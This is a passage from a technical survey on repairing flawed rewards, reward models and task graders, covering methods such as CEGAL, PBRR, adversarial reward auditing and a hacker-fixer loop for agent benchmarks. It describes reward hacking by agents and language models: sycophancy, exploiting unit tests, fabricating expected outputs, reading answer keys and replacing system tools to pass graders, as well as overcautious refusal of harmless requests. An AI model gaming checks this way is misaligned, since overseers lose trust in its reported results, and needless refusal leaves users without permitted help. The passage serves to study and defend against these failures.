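For example, suppose there are two features, being at the goal and being near a danger. The expert's expected features are (8, 0), the failing paths have (0, 4), and the only safe policy so far stays at the start and has (0, 0). The expression in brackets is then $(8k, -4(1-k))$, and the best weights point in the same direction:

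| $k$ | Weight on the goal | Weight on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.83 |

With only the demonstrations, the danger gets a weight of zero. Adding the failing paths makes this weight negative, and lowering $k$ increases the penalty relative to the reward for the goal.

CEGAL starts with a policy that is safe but may be useless, such as staying in the first cell, and with the result of ordinary apprenticeship learning. It sets $k$ to 1 and the lower bound on $k$ to 0, then works as follows:

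1. Check the newest policy. If it is safe and close enough to the expert, return it.
2. If it is safe but not close enough, keep it, make the current $k$ the new lower bound, and reset $k$ to 1.
3. If it is unsafe, add its failing paths to the list and move $k$ towards the lower bound (halfway, in the experiments).
4. Compute new weights and an optimal policy for them, and go back to step 1.

If policies fail at $k = 1$ and $k = 0.5$ but one passes at $k = 0.25$, the lower bound becomes 0.25. CEGAL then tries 1 again, followed by 0.625 and 0.4375 if the policies keep failing. These higher values give it a chance to find a safe policy that is closer to the expert. When an unsafe policy appears and $k$ is almost at the lower bound, CEGAL returns the safe policy it has found that is closest to the expert. Zhou and Li prove that the loop terminates.

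In the sketch compiler, a counterexample rules out every candidate that fails on it. In CEGAL, failing paths only shift the weights, so a later policy can repeat an earlier failure, and the checker must then detect it again.

The policy CEGAL returns always meets the safety formula, because the algorithm chooses only among policies that passed the check. This guarantee does not cover the learned weights. A reward is sound only if all its near-optimal policies are acceptable, but CEGAL checks only the one its planner computes for each set of weights. Another agent trained on the same weights could learn an unsafe policy with an equally high return.

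### Results with CEGAL

Zhou and Li first tested CEGAL on an 8 × 8 grid, where an agent travels from one corner to the opposite one past unsafe cells. At each step, the agent has a 20% chance of moving at random. The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations reached the goal safely. Ordinary apprenticeship learning found the goal but treated the unsafe cells like their neighbours, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one.

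With a 20% limit on the chance of entering an unsafe cell, CEGAL returned a policy with a 19.0% chance. That policy's reward gave low values to the unsafe cells and closely resembled the expert's true reward. With a 5% limit, the chance was 4.2%. Both policies are safer than the expert's own, so copying the expert more accurately would not have been enough.

The second test was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A run is unsafe if the pole leans more than 20° to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 from the centre on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations were safe and lasted the full 200 steps.

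| Policy | Chance of violation | Average steps | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 | – |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| CEGAL, limit 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| CEGAL, limit 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| CEGAL, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

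The safest policy lets the pole fall. CEGAL's policies met every safety limit, but they kept the pole up for less time than apprenticeship learning did, by 29 to 47 steps at limits of 10% and above and by 82 steps at 5%.

The safety limits don't fully account for these losses. The policy CEGAL returned for the 10% limit also meets all the looser limits, and it lasts at least as long as the policies returned for them. At the 5% limit, the violation rate was less than a hundredth of the limit, so a better safe policy may exist. That search reached its cap of 50 iterations.

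In the third test, a car in a valley must build up momentum to reach the top of a hill within 66 steps, and must stay below a speed limit near both edges of the track. Apprenticeship learning alone took 54 steps on average and had a 69.2% chance of speeding. CEGAL took 55 steps when the chance of speeding was capped at 50%, and 64 steps when it was capped at 30%. With a 20% cap, its policy had a 4.9% chance of speeding but never reached the top.

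The task may still be possible under the 20% limit, despite the failure there. All 2,000 demonstrations reached the top without speeding, in 40 steps on average, although the expert may also have had unsafe runs that were left out. The search or the choice of features may have caused the failure instead. The reward was a weighted sum of 20 features based on distances between states, and perhaps no such sum favours a fast and safe drive.

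### What the model checker needs

CEGAL needs a finite model of the environment, a list of features that can express a good reward, a written safety formula and an initial safe policy. The grid came with an exact model. For the cart and the car, Zhou and Li built finite models from sampled data. They used these models to calculate the violation rates in the tables but measured the average steps in the original simulators. The checker is complete only for the model, so a mismatch between the model and the simulator could hide a failure.

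Computation time also limits the method. Computing a policy and its features, checking the policy and generating a counterexample took about 1.4 seconds per iteration on the 64-cell grid and about 57 seconds with 4,096 cells. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta say their simulation-based search can handle larger state spaces than CEGAL.

Zhou and Li's later paper, *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021), drops the restriction to weighted sums. The designer writes the reward as a program sketch, with holes for the numbers, and adds constraints on those numbers. In one example, an agent in a gridworld must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the reward is 1 for picking up the key and −0.5 for dropping it, the agent can gain 0.5 each time it drops the key and picks it up again. Requiring the two rewards to add up to zero or less prevents this.

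Zhou and Li's algorithm then fills the holes so that good behaviour under the reward looks like the expert's demonstrations. The designer has to think of the constraints beforehand, and Zhou and Li caution that a program can satisfy them all and still be an ineffective reward. A counterexample loop could supply constraints one at a time, as a search finds loopholes.

### Inferring a reward machine

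In some tasks, the right reward depends on what has already happened. A robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office should get a reward at the office only if it has been to the coffee machine. A reward machine handles this with a small automaton that moves between a few internal states in response to events such as "coffee" and "office", and outputs a reward on each move. The states act as memory, so a reward machine could also express the task from Abel and colleagues in which an agent must keep moving in whichever direction it chose first.

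Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, infer the machine while the agent learns. The agent trains with the current machine and records the events and rewards of each run. If the machine would have paid different rewards for those events, the run is a counterexample. A solver then finds the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far. On the coffee task, the loop could run like this:

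1. The first machine has one state and always pays 0.
2. The robot happens to visit the coffee machine and then the office, and receives 1. The smallest machine that fits has one state and pays 1 for "office".
3. The robot goes straight to the office and receives 0. No machine with one state can pay both 0 and 1 for "office", so the solver tries two states. "Coffee" now moves the machine to its second state, and "office" pays 1 only there.

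Without the preference for small machines, the solver could give each run its own chain of states, which would fit past runs but predict nothing about new ones. Finding the smallest machine is computationally hard (the decision problem is NP-complete). In their experiments, Xu and colleagues instead used a fast method that merges states as long as the result still fits the data. Their proof of convergence to an optimal policy does not cover this method.

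They also reduced the amount of retraining needed by processing counterexamples in batches and reusing what the agent had learned wherever a state of the new machine was equivalent to a state of the old one. Two states are equivalent if they give the same rewards for every possible sequence of later events. The best actions are then the same too, which makes this a safer warm start than carrying over the whole policy.

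In one test, a car had to stop for exactly one time unit at junctions on ordinary roads and not stop at all on priority roads. It received a reward of 1 at the end of the run if it had reached its destination and followed these rules. The method learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two standard methods still received almost no reward after two million. The inferred machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of events that could occur.

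All this assumes that the environment already gives the right rewards. A counterexample shows that the agent's model of the reward differs from the environment's actual rewards, and the repair makes them match. If the environment gives the delivery robot a reward of 1 for each pass of the checkpoint, the method will infer a machine with the same loophole.

The same inference could repair a reward function if someone who knows the intended objective supplied the correct reward values. Suppose the designers relabel a circling run so that only the first pass earns 1. This contradicts the current machine, but a two-state machine fits the new labels. Its first pass gives 1 and moves it to the second state, where further passes give nothing. The direct route then earns 11 and the loop earns 1, however many passes the layout allows. With a fixed bonus, the designers had to lower the amount each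 time the search found a longer loop. However, relabeling requires them to give the reward at every step of a run, whereas a verdict on the requirement $\varphi$ is a single yes or no.

### Noisy rewards and events

People and judging models do not always give the same verdict on the same behaviour, which is a problem for a method that requires an exact fit. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that when rewards are noisy, either no reward machine fits the runs or the machine grows very large because it fits the noise.

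One method uses reward machines that give random rewards, and it counts a run as a counterexample only if some reward differs from its expected value by more than a known tolerance. In one task, an agent mines ore and sells it at a fluctuating price. If platinum has an expected price of 1.1 and the tolerance is 0.1, a sale at 1.15 is consistent with the machine and a sale at 1.3 is a counterexample. The method may then correct the machine's expected values or infer a new machine. It also requires that noise does not hide the difference between two rewards. For example, it cannot reliably distinguish a reward that varies between 0 and 1 from one that varies between 0.1 and 0.2, although their averages are 0.5 and 0.15.

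The events can be noisy too, because a sensor may report coffee where there is none. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) extends the method of Xu and colleagues to uncertain events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, keep a probability for each state that the machine might be in. They infer a new machine when the agent produces a run that the current one probably misclassifies. Each recorded run carries a penalty for leaving it unexplained, and the solver minimises

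$$\text{length of the machine's rules} + \text{total penalty of the runs that it does not fit}$$

The solver ignores a doubtful run if ignoring it adds a penalty of 2 but fitting it would add 5 to the length. The agents performed about as well as those with hand-written machines, and better than those that used a recurrent neural network as memory. A reward-repair loop could use the same formula to avoid changing a working reward after a single false alarm.

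The learner can also choose which runs to ask about. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020), an algorithm called L* selects questions that would identify the machine and guides the agent to answer them.

### Refining a specification

Designers can also describe the task in logic and let software derive the reward. In SpectRL, a language for such specifications, each instruction is to reach one region while staying inside another, and designers combine instructions in sequence or as alternatives. SpectRL turns the specification into a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are subtasks, such as getting from the corridor to the goal without touching a wall. The learning algorithm then trains a separate policy for each edge, using a reward specific to that edge.

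Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which changes the specification when learning goes badly. If the policy for an edge completes its subtask less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec collects sample runs and tries four changes in order:

- It shrinks the target to the area around the points that the agent actually reached, and removes the places where runs failed from the permitted region.
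- It adds a waypoint, based on the midpoints of successful runs.
- It restricts the starting region to the side of a dividing line where runs tended to succeed.
- It adds a detour through another region that already leads to the target.

AutoSpec retrains the edge after each change and keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the threshold. The reward comes from the specification, so each accepted change also changes the reward.

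Ambadkar and colleagues proved that every run that satisfies the refined specification $\phi_r$ also satisfies the original one $\phi$:

$$(\zeta \models \phi_r) \;\Rightarrow\; (\zeta \models \phi)$$

For instance, a smaller target lies inside the old one, and a detour must stay within the region that the original edge permitted. The agent therefore cannot succeed by completing an easier task than the designers specified.

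In a small building with nine rooms, the goal region included a blocked room. Removing that room from the goal raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In another test, adding a waypoint on a long route raised the rate from 20% to 90%. For a building of 100 rooms with random walls and regions, Ambadkar and colleagues report a rise from about 20% to about 60%, though the final figure in their appendix is nearer 50%. The average time increased from about 240 to 390 seconds.

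The experiments used a 99% threshold, yet some refined edges succeeded only 50–70% of the time. AutoSpec's published rule would have rejected those changes, so the experiments presumably accepted smaller improvements.

AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. With LSTS, a learning algorithm that spreads its effort across all the edges, the agent never completed several subtasks in the 100-room building, so AutoSpec could not refine them. AutoSpec worked better with DiRL, which explores the edges one after another.

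AutoSpec starts a repair when the agent fails to satisfy the specification, so it does not catch an agent that satisfies the specification through a loophole. Suppose a specification requires a robot to reach the customer's building, but the designers want it to reach the front door. A robot that always stops at the back wall has a success rate of 100%, so AutoSpec makes no change. AutoSpec also cannot relax a specification that forbids acceptable behaviour, because it can only make the requirements stricter.

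Closing a loophole, however, requires a stricter specification. If a person marked the run to the back wall as a failure, the designers could use the same operations to remove that wall from the target or to add the front path as a waypoint. The robot would then have to both satisfy the original specification and avoid the marked failure.

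## Repairing learned rewards and proxies from human preferences

There is no formula for goals such as a well-managed epidemic or a helpful answer, so designers rely on people, or on models trained on people's past judgments, to recognise failures. Each judgment is usually a comparison of two runs or two answers, and designers repair the reward by fitting a numerical correction to many such comparisons.

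### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a hand-written proxy and leave it in place. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s, a, s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

The correction is a neural network that takes the state, the action and the next state. A proxy can lead to terrible behaviour and still be wrong about only a few transitions, so learning the correction may take less data than learning a whole reward. The designers also supply a reference policy, which can be crude. Each round has four steps:

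1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect $k$ runs of this policy and $k$ runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run is better in each of the $k^2$ pairs.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers so far, and go back to step 1.

Training the policy also serves as the search for loopholes in the reward, because a well-trained policy exploits whichever loophole yields the highest return. The evidence of a loophole is a pair of runs in which the person prefers the reference run but the current reward gives the other run a higher return.

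The usual loss for learning from comparisons, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$, is low when the reward makes the person's answers probable under the earlier formula, $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Because only the difference in return, $d$, matters, this loss does not determine whether to raise the better run or lower the worse one. PBRR adds two penalties that do:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^+ + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^-$$

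- $\mathcal{L}^+$ covers the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. It is the average of $g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2$, where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a run, so it discourages any change to either run.
- $\mathcal{L}^-$ covers the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It is the average of $g(\tau)^2$ for the better run only, so lowering the worse run costs nothing.

With the delivery robot's original bonus of 1 and the layout that allows 15 passes, the trained policy circles and earns 15. The reference policy delivers by a long detour that misses the checkpoint, and earns 10. A person prefers the detour. Neither policy takes the direct route, which would earn 11.

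To give the person's answer a probability of 88%, the corrected reward must put the detour 2 points ahead, which means changing the difference between the two routes by 7 points. The table compares three ways to do this, assuming each correction applies to moves that no other route uses.

| Correction | Detour | Loop | $\mathcal{L}^-$ | Best route afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the detour by 7 | 17 | 15 | 49 | Detour |
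| Raise the detour by 3.5 and lower the loop by 3.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 12.25 | Detour |
| Lower the loop by 7 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Direct route |

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the same in all three cases. The first two corrections teach the robot to copy a mediocre reference policy. The third removes the incentive to circle, and the robot then finds the direct route because the proxy already rewarded that route correctly.

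This works best when the proxy errs by giving too much reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue is true of most known cases of reward hacking. Some proxies give too little, so PBRR weakens both penalties as it collects more pairs that the proxy ranked correctly. In the experiments, each penalty's weight is 10 divided by the number of such pairs.

### Results on four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks in which training on the proxy leads to reward hacking:

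| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Resulting behaviour | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic control | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real governments' strategies |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller |
| Highway merge | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a human-driving model |
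| Watering tomatoes on a grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | The agent stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

They compared it with five other methods. One kept the proxy and penalised the policy for straying from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with this penalty and one without. The other two learned a correction with the usual loss, again one with the penalty and one without. They ran each method with three random seeds and measured the true return.

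After two updates, PBRR was well ahead of every other method on three tasks and level with the best one on the highway merge. By the end, it matched or beat all of them on every task and outperformed the reference policies. On the highway merge, its lead was never statistically significant against all the other methods. Several other methods did well at times but got worse as more answers came in, which is a serious drawback for a designer who has no true score for choosing the best round.

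The reference policy matters more for contrast than for skill. When the researchers replaced it with a randomly initialised network, the results hardly changed.

Both the loss and the choice of pairs contributed to the results. With the usual loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower on all four tasks. In the tomato task, the reference policy visits only three tomatoes. The usual loss raised the reward along that policy's path, so the agent went to those three and did not explore the rest of the grid. Removing only one of the two penalties worsened results in epidemic control and insulin dosing, but not in the other two tasks.

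Training the other correction methods with PBRR's loss did not make them as data-efficient as PBRR, except on the highway merge task. Using half of the comparisons for pairs of runs from the trained policy slowed early progress on the tomato and epidemic tasks, although it eventually gave a better result on the epidemic task.

In these experiments, a program generated the answers in place of people. It used the true reward and the same probability formula that PBRR assumes. Under this formula, when two returns differ by 10 points, the program picks the worse run about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people also make mistakes for other reasons, such as overlooking a brief event in a long run.

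The number of comparisons would also be a burden for a person. The tomato and highway tasks used 361 per round, and epidemic control used 6,241, which would take about 104 hours at one minute each. Those 6,241 pairs come from 158 runs, however, so a person who could grade each run once would have far less to do.

The researchers chose the network's size and learning rate using runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer would not have. They did the same for the methods that learn from scratch, so this does not obviously favour PBRR, but it may make all the results look better than they would in practice.

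### Residual reward models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also add a learned correction to a known reward, but they train it with the usual loss. Their correction receives the proxy's value as an extra input, and its output always lies between −1 and 1:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\big(s, a, r_0(s,a)\big)$$

The known part $r_0$ can be a hand-written formula, a program written by a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations. Rescaling makes its size comparable to that of the correction. The comparisons are between short segments of the current agent's behaviour, with no reference policy.

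On eight simulated robot tasks, mostly with answers generated from the true reward, this approach learned faster than PEBBLE, which learns the reward from scratch. Keeping the known reward separate from the correction also helped. When Cao and colleagues used preferences to fine-tune a reward inferred from demonstrations, a robot arm learned to press a button in only 20% of attempts. When they instead kept that reward fixed and added a correction, the arm succeeded every time.

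The known reward also makes the method less sensitive to wrong answers. With 10% of the answers reversed, a method that learned from scratch pressed the button in 16.0% of attempts, while one that corrected a hand-written proxy did so in 98.8%. With 15% reversed, the success rates fell to 2.3% and 46.0%.

Cao and colleagues also ran a test with five human volunteers, who answered 400 comparisons for a task in which a robot arm opens a window. The corrected proxy again learned faster than PEBBLE. The screen showed each segment's total reward as a guide, so the volunteers were not judging from the animations alone.

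Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reimplemented the same approach with a different learning algorithm, and it did poorly in their experiments. In the tomato task, the first policy heads for the sprinkler and passes three tomatoes on the way. Comparing its runs shows only that passing more of those three is better. The correction raises their value, the next policy stays in the same area, and the agent never tries the tomatoes in the other half of the grid.

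The robot tasks don't have this problem, probably because their proxies lead the agent towards the goal. A reward for moving the hand closer to an object is incomplete, but an agent that follows it gets into positions where further comparisons are useful. When Cao and colleagues tested a reversed proxy, which rewards moving away, the arm still learned to press the button because the learned correction treated low proxy values as good.

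### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the proxy is usually a reward model. The environment configuration is the prompt, and the behaviour is the model's answer. Random prompts and answers seldom reveal the reward model's mistakes, so several methods use the reward model's scores to find them.

In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use a method called REFORM to find a reward model's scoring mistakes. To find good answers that score too low, they use a language model trained to give good answers and, at each word, choose the likely continuation that the reward model scores lowest. To find bad answers that score too high, they use a model trained on reversed preferences and choose the continuation with the highest score. An extra term keeps the text readable.

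Pathmanathan and Huang search for new versions of training answers that the reward model ranks wrongly. A failure is either a new version of a good answer that scores below the original bad answer to the same prompt, or a new version of a bad answer that scores above the original good one. They search only around the 5% of training pairs that they expect to influence the reward model most. They then add the failures to the training data with the correct ranking and retrain the reward model from scratch.

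REFORM was tested on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, one with about 42,500 training pairs and the other with about 75,100. Another language model altered the test answers in four ways, such as padding them or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than the originals did, though they did slightly worse when the harmful words were in capitals.

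This method takes its labels from the generator. It labels a variant as good because a model trained to give good answers wrote it, even though the search pushed that model towards unusual text. If some of these variants are bad, retraining teaches the reward model to prefer them. A separate language model rated how well the variants kept their intended quality, but Pathmanathan and Huang added them to the training data without a human check. They suggest that developers could collect human verdicts at this stage.

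Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), uses disagreement among several reward models to find poor answers that score highly, then adds them to the training data. This makes the language model's training more stable but requires about three times the usual computation. The search can also miss an answer that all the reward models overrate, which is likely when they have learned the same bias from the same data.

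### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Developers can reduce the reward for suspicious answers without retraining the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with two networks. The Hacker is a language model that searches for answers with undeservedly high scores. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine.

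The Hacker trains to maximise

$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)$$

with a further penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text. Here $R$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If the Auditor gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is only −0.11, but at 0.1 it is −2.3. The Hacker therefore gains most from exploits that the Auditor does not yet recognise, and the Auditor then trains on those.

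Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the Auditor needs a way to choose which ones to use as negative examples. Beigi and colleagues compare each of the Hacker's answers with a human-ranked pair of answers to the same prompt. They treat the Hacker's answer as suspicious if it scores above the preferred answer but, in the reward model's activations, differs from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does.

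In a second stage, the developers train the actual language model on a reduced reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y) \cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

On a test set of 1,000 high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. The reward model's scores hardly differed, averaging 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with probability 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with probability 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula works only with positive scores, because scaling down a negative score would raise it.

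The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three language models tested. Sycophancy is the share of test cases in which the model gives in to a user who wrongly disagrees. Code gaming is the share of programs that exploit the tests, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming | Programs passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
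| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Among the methods that used reinforcement learning, the Auditor gave the best result on every measure except helpfulness, which was slightly higher with the original reward model. Code gaming was still almost five times as common with the Auditor as before reinforcement learning.

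The fourth row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same Hacker but repairs the reward model by retraining. This method reduced exploits more than Adv-RM did, which suggests that the Hacker finds more useful counterexamples, but it reduced them less than the Auditor did. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to retraining being a one-time fix that the language model can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor checks every answer during training. However, the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so its advantage may come instead from using the reward model's activations, which contain information that the final score leaves out.

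An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit partly generalises to others. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals, and it can miss faults that come from the human preference rankings, because it uses those rankings as its standard.

### Reconstructing and editing a reward

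Sometimes developers have a trained language model but no access to the reward it was trained on. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward from the change in the model's behaviour, find the parts linked to reward hacking, and train the model again without them. The method has four steps:

1. Collect answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning. Train a network to score them so that it can pick the later model's answer out of a set of five.
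2. Split the network's score into contributions from many separate features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a few features at a time.
3. Take a small set of answers that people have labelled as reward hacking, and flag the features that contribute unusually much to their scores.
4. Change the reward to deal with the flagged features, and fine-tune the model.

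The method's first step optimises for explaining behaviour, and no step searches for new exploits. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of a failure the developers already know about.

When Beigi and colleagues applied the first step to models trained on known rewards, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. They then tried four repairs. The table gives results from two tests. The first treats a known reward as the truth and measures the gap, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The second counts refusals of harmless requests by a model that had learned to be too cautious.

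| Repair | Gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Leave out the flagged features | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Subtract a penalty for them | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Cap their average contribution | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Fine-tune on the model's own best answers | 0.71 | 11.5% |

With the penalty, the true reward also rose, from 3.52 to 4.38, so the gap did not shrink only because the proxy reward fell. The last repair samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one that scores best under the penalised reward, and trains the model to imitate it. It takes about half the computation of the others and gives somewhat weaker results.

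### Over-correction

A repair can overcorrect and lower the reward for good behaviour. Suppose the designers respond to a circling robot by subtracting 1 from its reward each time it passes the checkpoint. The direct route then earns 9 and the detour 10, so the robot takes the detour. A search for violations of $\varphi$ would not find this mistake, because the parcel still arrives. The designers also need to check that known good runs still score well.

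PBRR includes a version of this check in its loss, since $\mathcal{L}^+$ discourages changes to the rewards of runs that the proxy ranked correctly. This can also stop the repair too early. In a small example by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the repaired reward leads to an action that is better than the reference policy's but not the best available. The person and the proxy both rank that action above the reference policy's, so the loss doesn't lead to any further change. The penalties apply to the total correction along a run, so a large increase at one step and an equal decrease at another can cancel out.

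PBRR can also recover when the proxy is too harsh. In a version of the tomato task, the proxy penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes, so PBRR had to raise the reward for those visits. It reached a nearly optimal policy but needed more comparisons than with the original proxy.

Residual reward models directly limit the damage, because the correction can lower a step's reward by at most 1. The same limit can leave a loophole open. For example, if circling gives a reward of 3 per step after rescaling, the correction can reduce that only to 2.

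Training a reward model only on its failures risks making it worse at ranking ordinary pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang measured how often their reward model ranked ordinary test pairs correctly. On one dataset, retraining on the original data plus the failures lowered its accuracy from 68.75% to 67.01%, or about nine of 512 pairs. When they fine-tuned the existing model on the failures alone, accuracy fell to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations raised it only to 52.32%.

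With an Auditor, the exponent $\gamma$ sets the balance between reducing reward for exploits and preserving it for genuine answers. Beigi and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ from zero at first improved both honesty and usefulness, because exploits lost reward much faster than genuine answers did. The best value was 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for code. Above that, exploits continued to decline, but the model also lost reward for good work. Even at the best settings, genuine answers lost about a fifth of their reward and their order changed somewhat, with a rank correlation between 0.58 and 0.75 for their original and reduced rewards.

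To avoid over-correction, *IR³* flags a feature only when its contribution to the score on hacked answers is far enough above its usual level, with a threshold of 2 standard deviations. Suppose one feature usually contributes 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contributes 2.2 on the hacked answers. Another usually contributes 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contributes 1.1. The first adds more reward, but it is only 0.4 standard deviations above normal and may well represent helpfulness, so it is not flagged. The second is flagged because it is 3 standard deviations above normal.

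The refusal test also checks for over-correction, since a careless repair of an overcautious model could make it comply with dangerous requests. With the penalty, the model refused 91.2% of harmful requests, up from 89.8% before the repair.

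## Repairing programs that award reward

Developers train and test language-model agents on tasks that a program scores, such as configuring a server or fixing a bug. The program, called a grader, runs tests on the result and awards 1 if they all pass. Graders are consistent and fast enough to score far more runs than people could judge. But most tasks need their own tests, and many of those tests have loopholes. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, note that a growing market for such tasks pressures suppliers to deliver them quickly, often without checking how an agent could cheat. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run during which the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments. Some environments had exposed the correct answer, for example in a project's version history.

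Graders also suit counterexample-guided repair. Most give a maximum reward of 1, so a run that earns 1 is optimal. If the agent earned that reward without doing the task, the run is a counterexample, and nobody has to compare it with every other policy. Testing a repaired grader doesn't require training an agent, because a capable language model will look for loopholes when instructed to.

### An audit of terminal tasks

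In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line agents. They told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass each grader without doing the task, and withheld the grader's code. The models passed in 4,848 runs, and a language-model judge classified 3,632 of these as reward hacking. The hacks affected 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

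The exact number of affected tasks is uncertain because reports differ. Bercovich and colleagues also report 3,632 hacking runs but count 331 affected tasks, while *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 323. For Terminal Bench 2.0, the two counts are 14 and 13, respectively. The researchers told the models to cheat, so the audit doesn't measure how often agents would use these loopholes unprompted.

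In 2,243 of the hacking runs, the agent submitted work that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071 it fabricated the expected output, in 529 it read the grader's code or an answer key, and in 428 it replaced or altered system tools. Some runs fall into more than one category. In one task, the agent had to write a script that monitors disk health, but its script ignored the diagnostic data and judged each disk by its filename.

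Many tasks have several independent loopholes, so a single repair is often not enough. One task asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by faking the software packages, the running process or the program that reports the resolutions. Closing any one of these loopholes would leave the other two open.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten benchmarks with a tool that analyzes a benchmark's code before attacking it. The tool achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most of the 219 flaws it found affected either one task or the whole benchmark.

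### The hacker-fixer loop

Zeng and colleagues repair graders in a loop that uses language models in three roles. A hacker looks for loopholes, a fixer closes them, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that it can still be done. For the terminal tasks, the loop uses GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the ones that later attack the repaired graders.

The loop starts by separating the grader from the agent's workspace, because an agent that shares a container (an isolated software environment) with the grader can tamper with the grader's tools. The software runs a known solution in a disposable container, records which files change, and drafts a list of the files that the grader needs. Grading then takes place in a fresh container that receives only those files. The solver checks that the task still works, and the researchers collect known legitimate solutions for later use.

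Each round then has five steps:

1. The hacker reads the grader's code and the file list, and has up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task.
2. If an attempt earns the reward, a judging model decides whether it was a hack or an honest solution.
3. The fixer receives the exploit and some legitimate solutions. It can patch the grader, the agent's working environment or the file list, but not the task's instructions.
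4. The patch goes through three acceptance tests: a review, a replay of the known legitimate solutions and a fresh solve. If it fails, the fixer receives the reasons and tries again.
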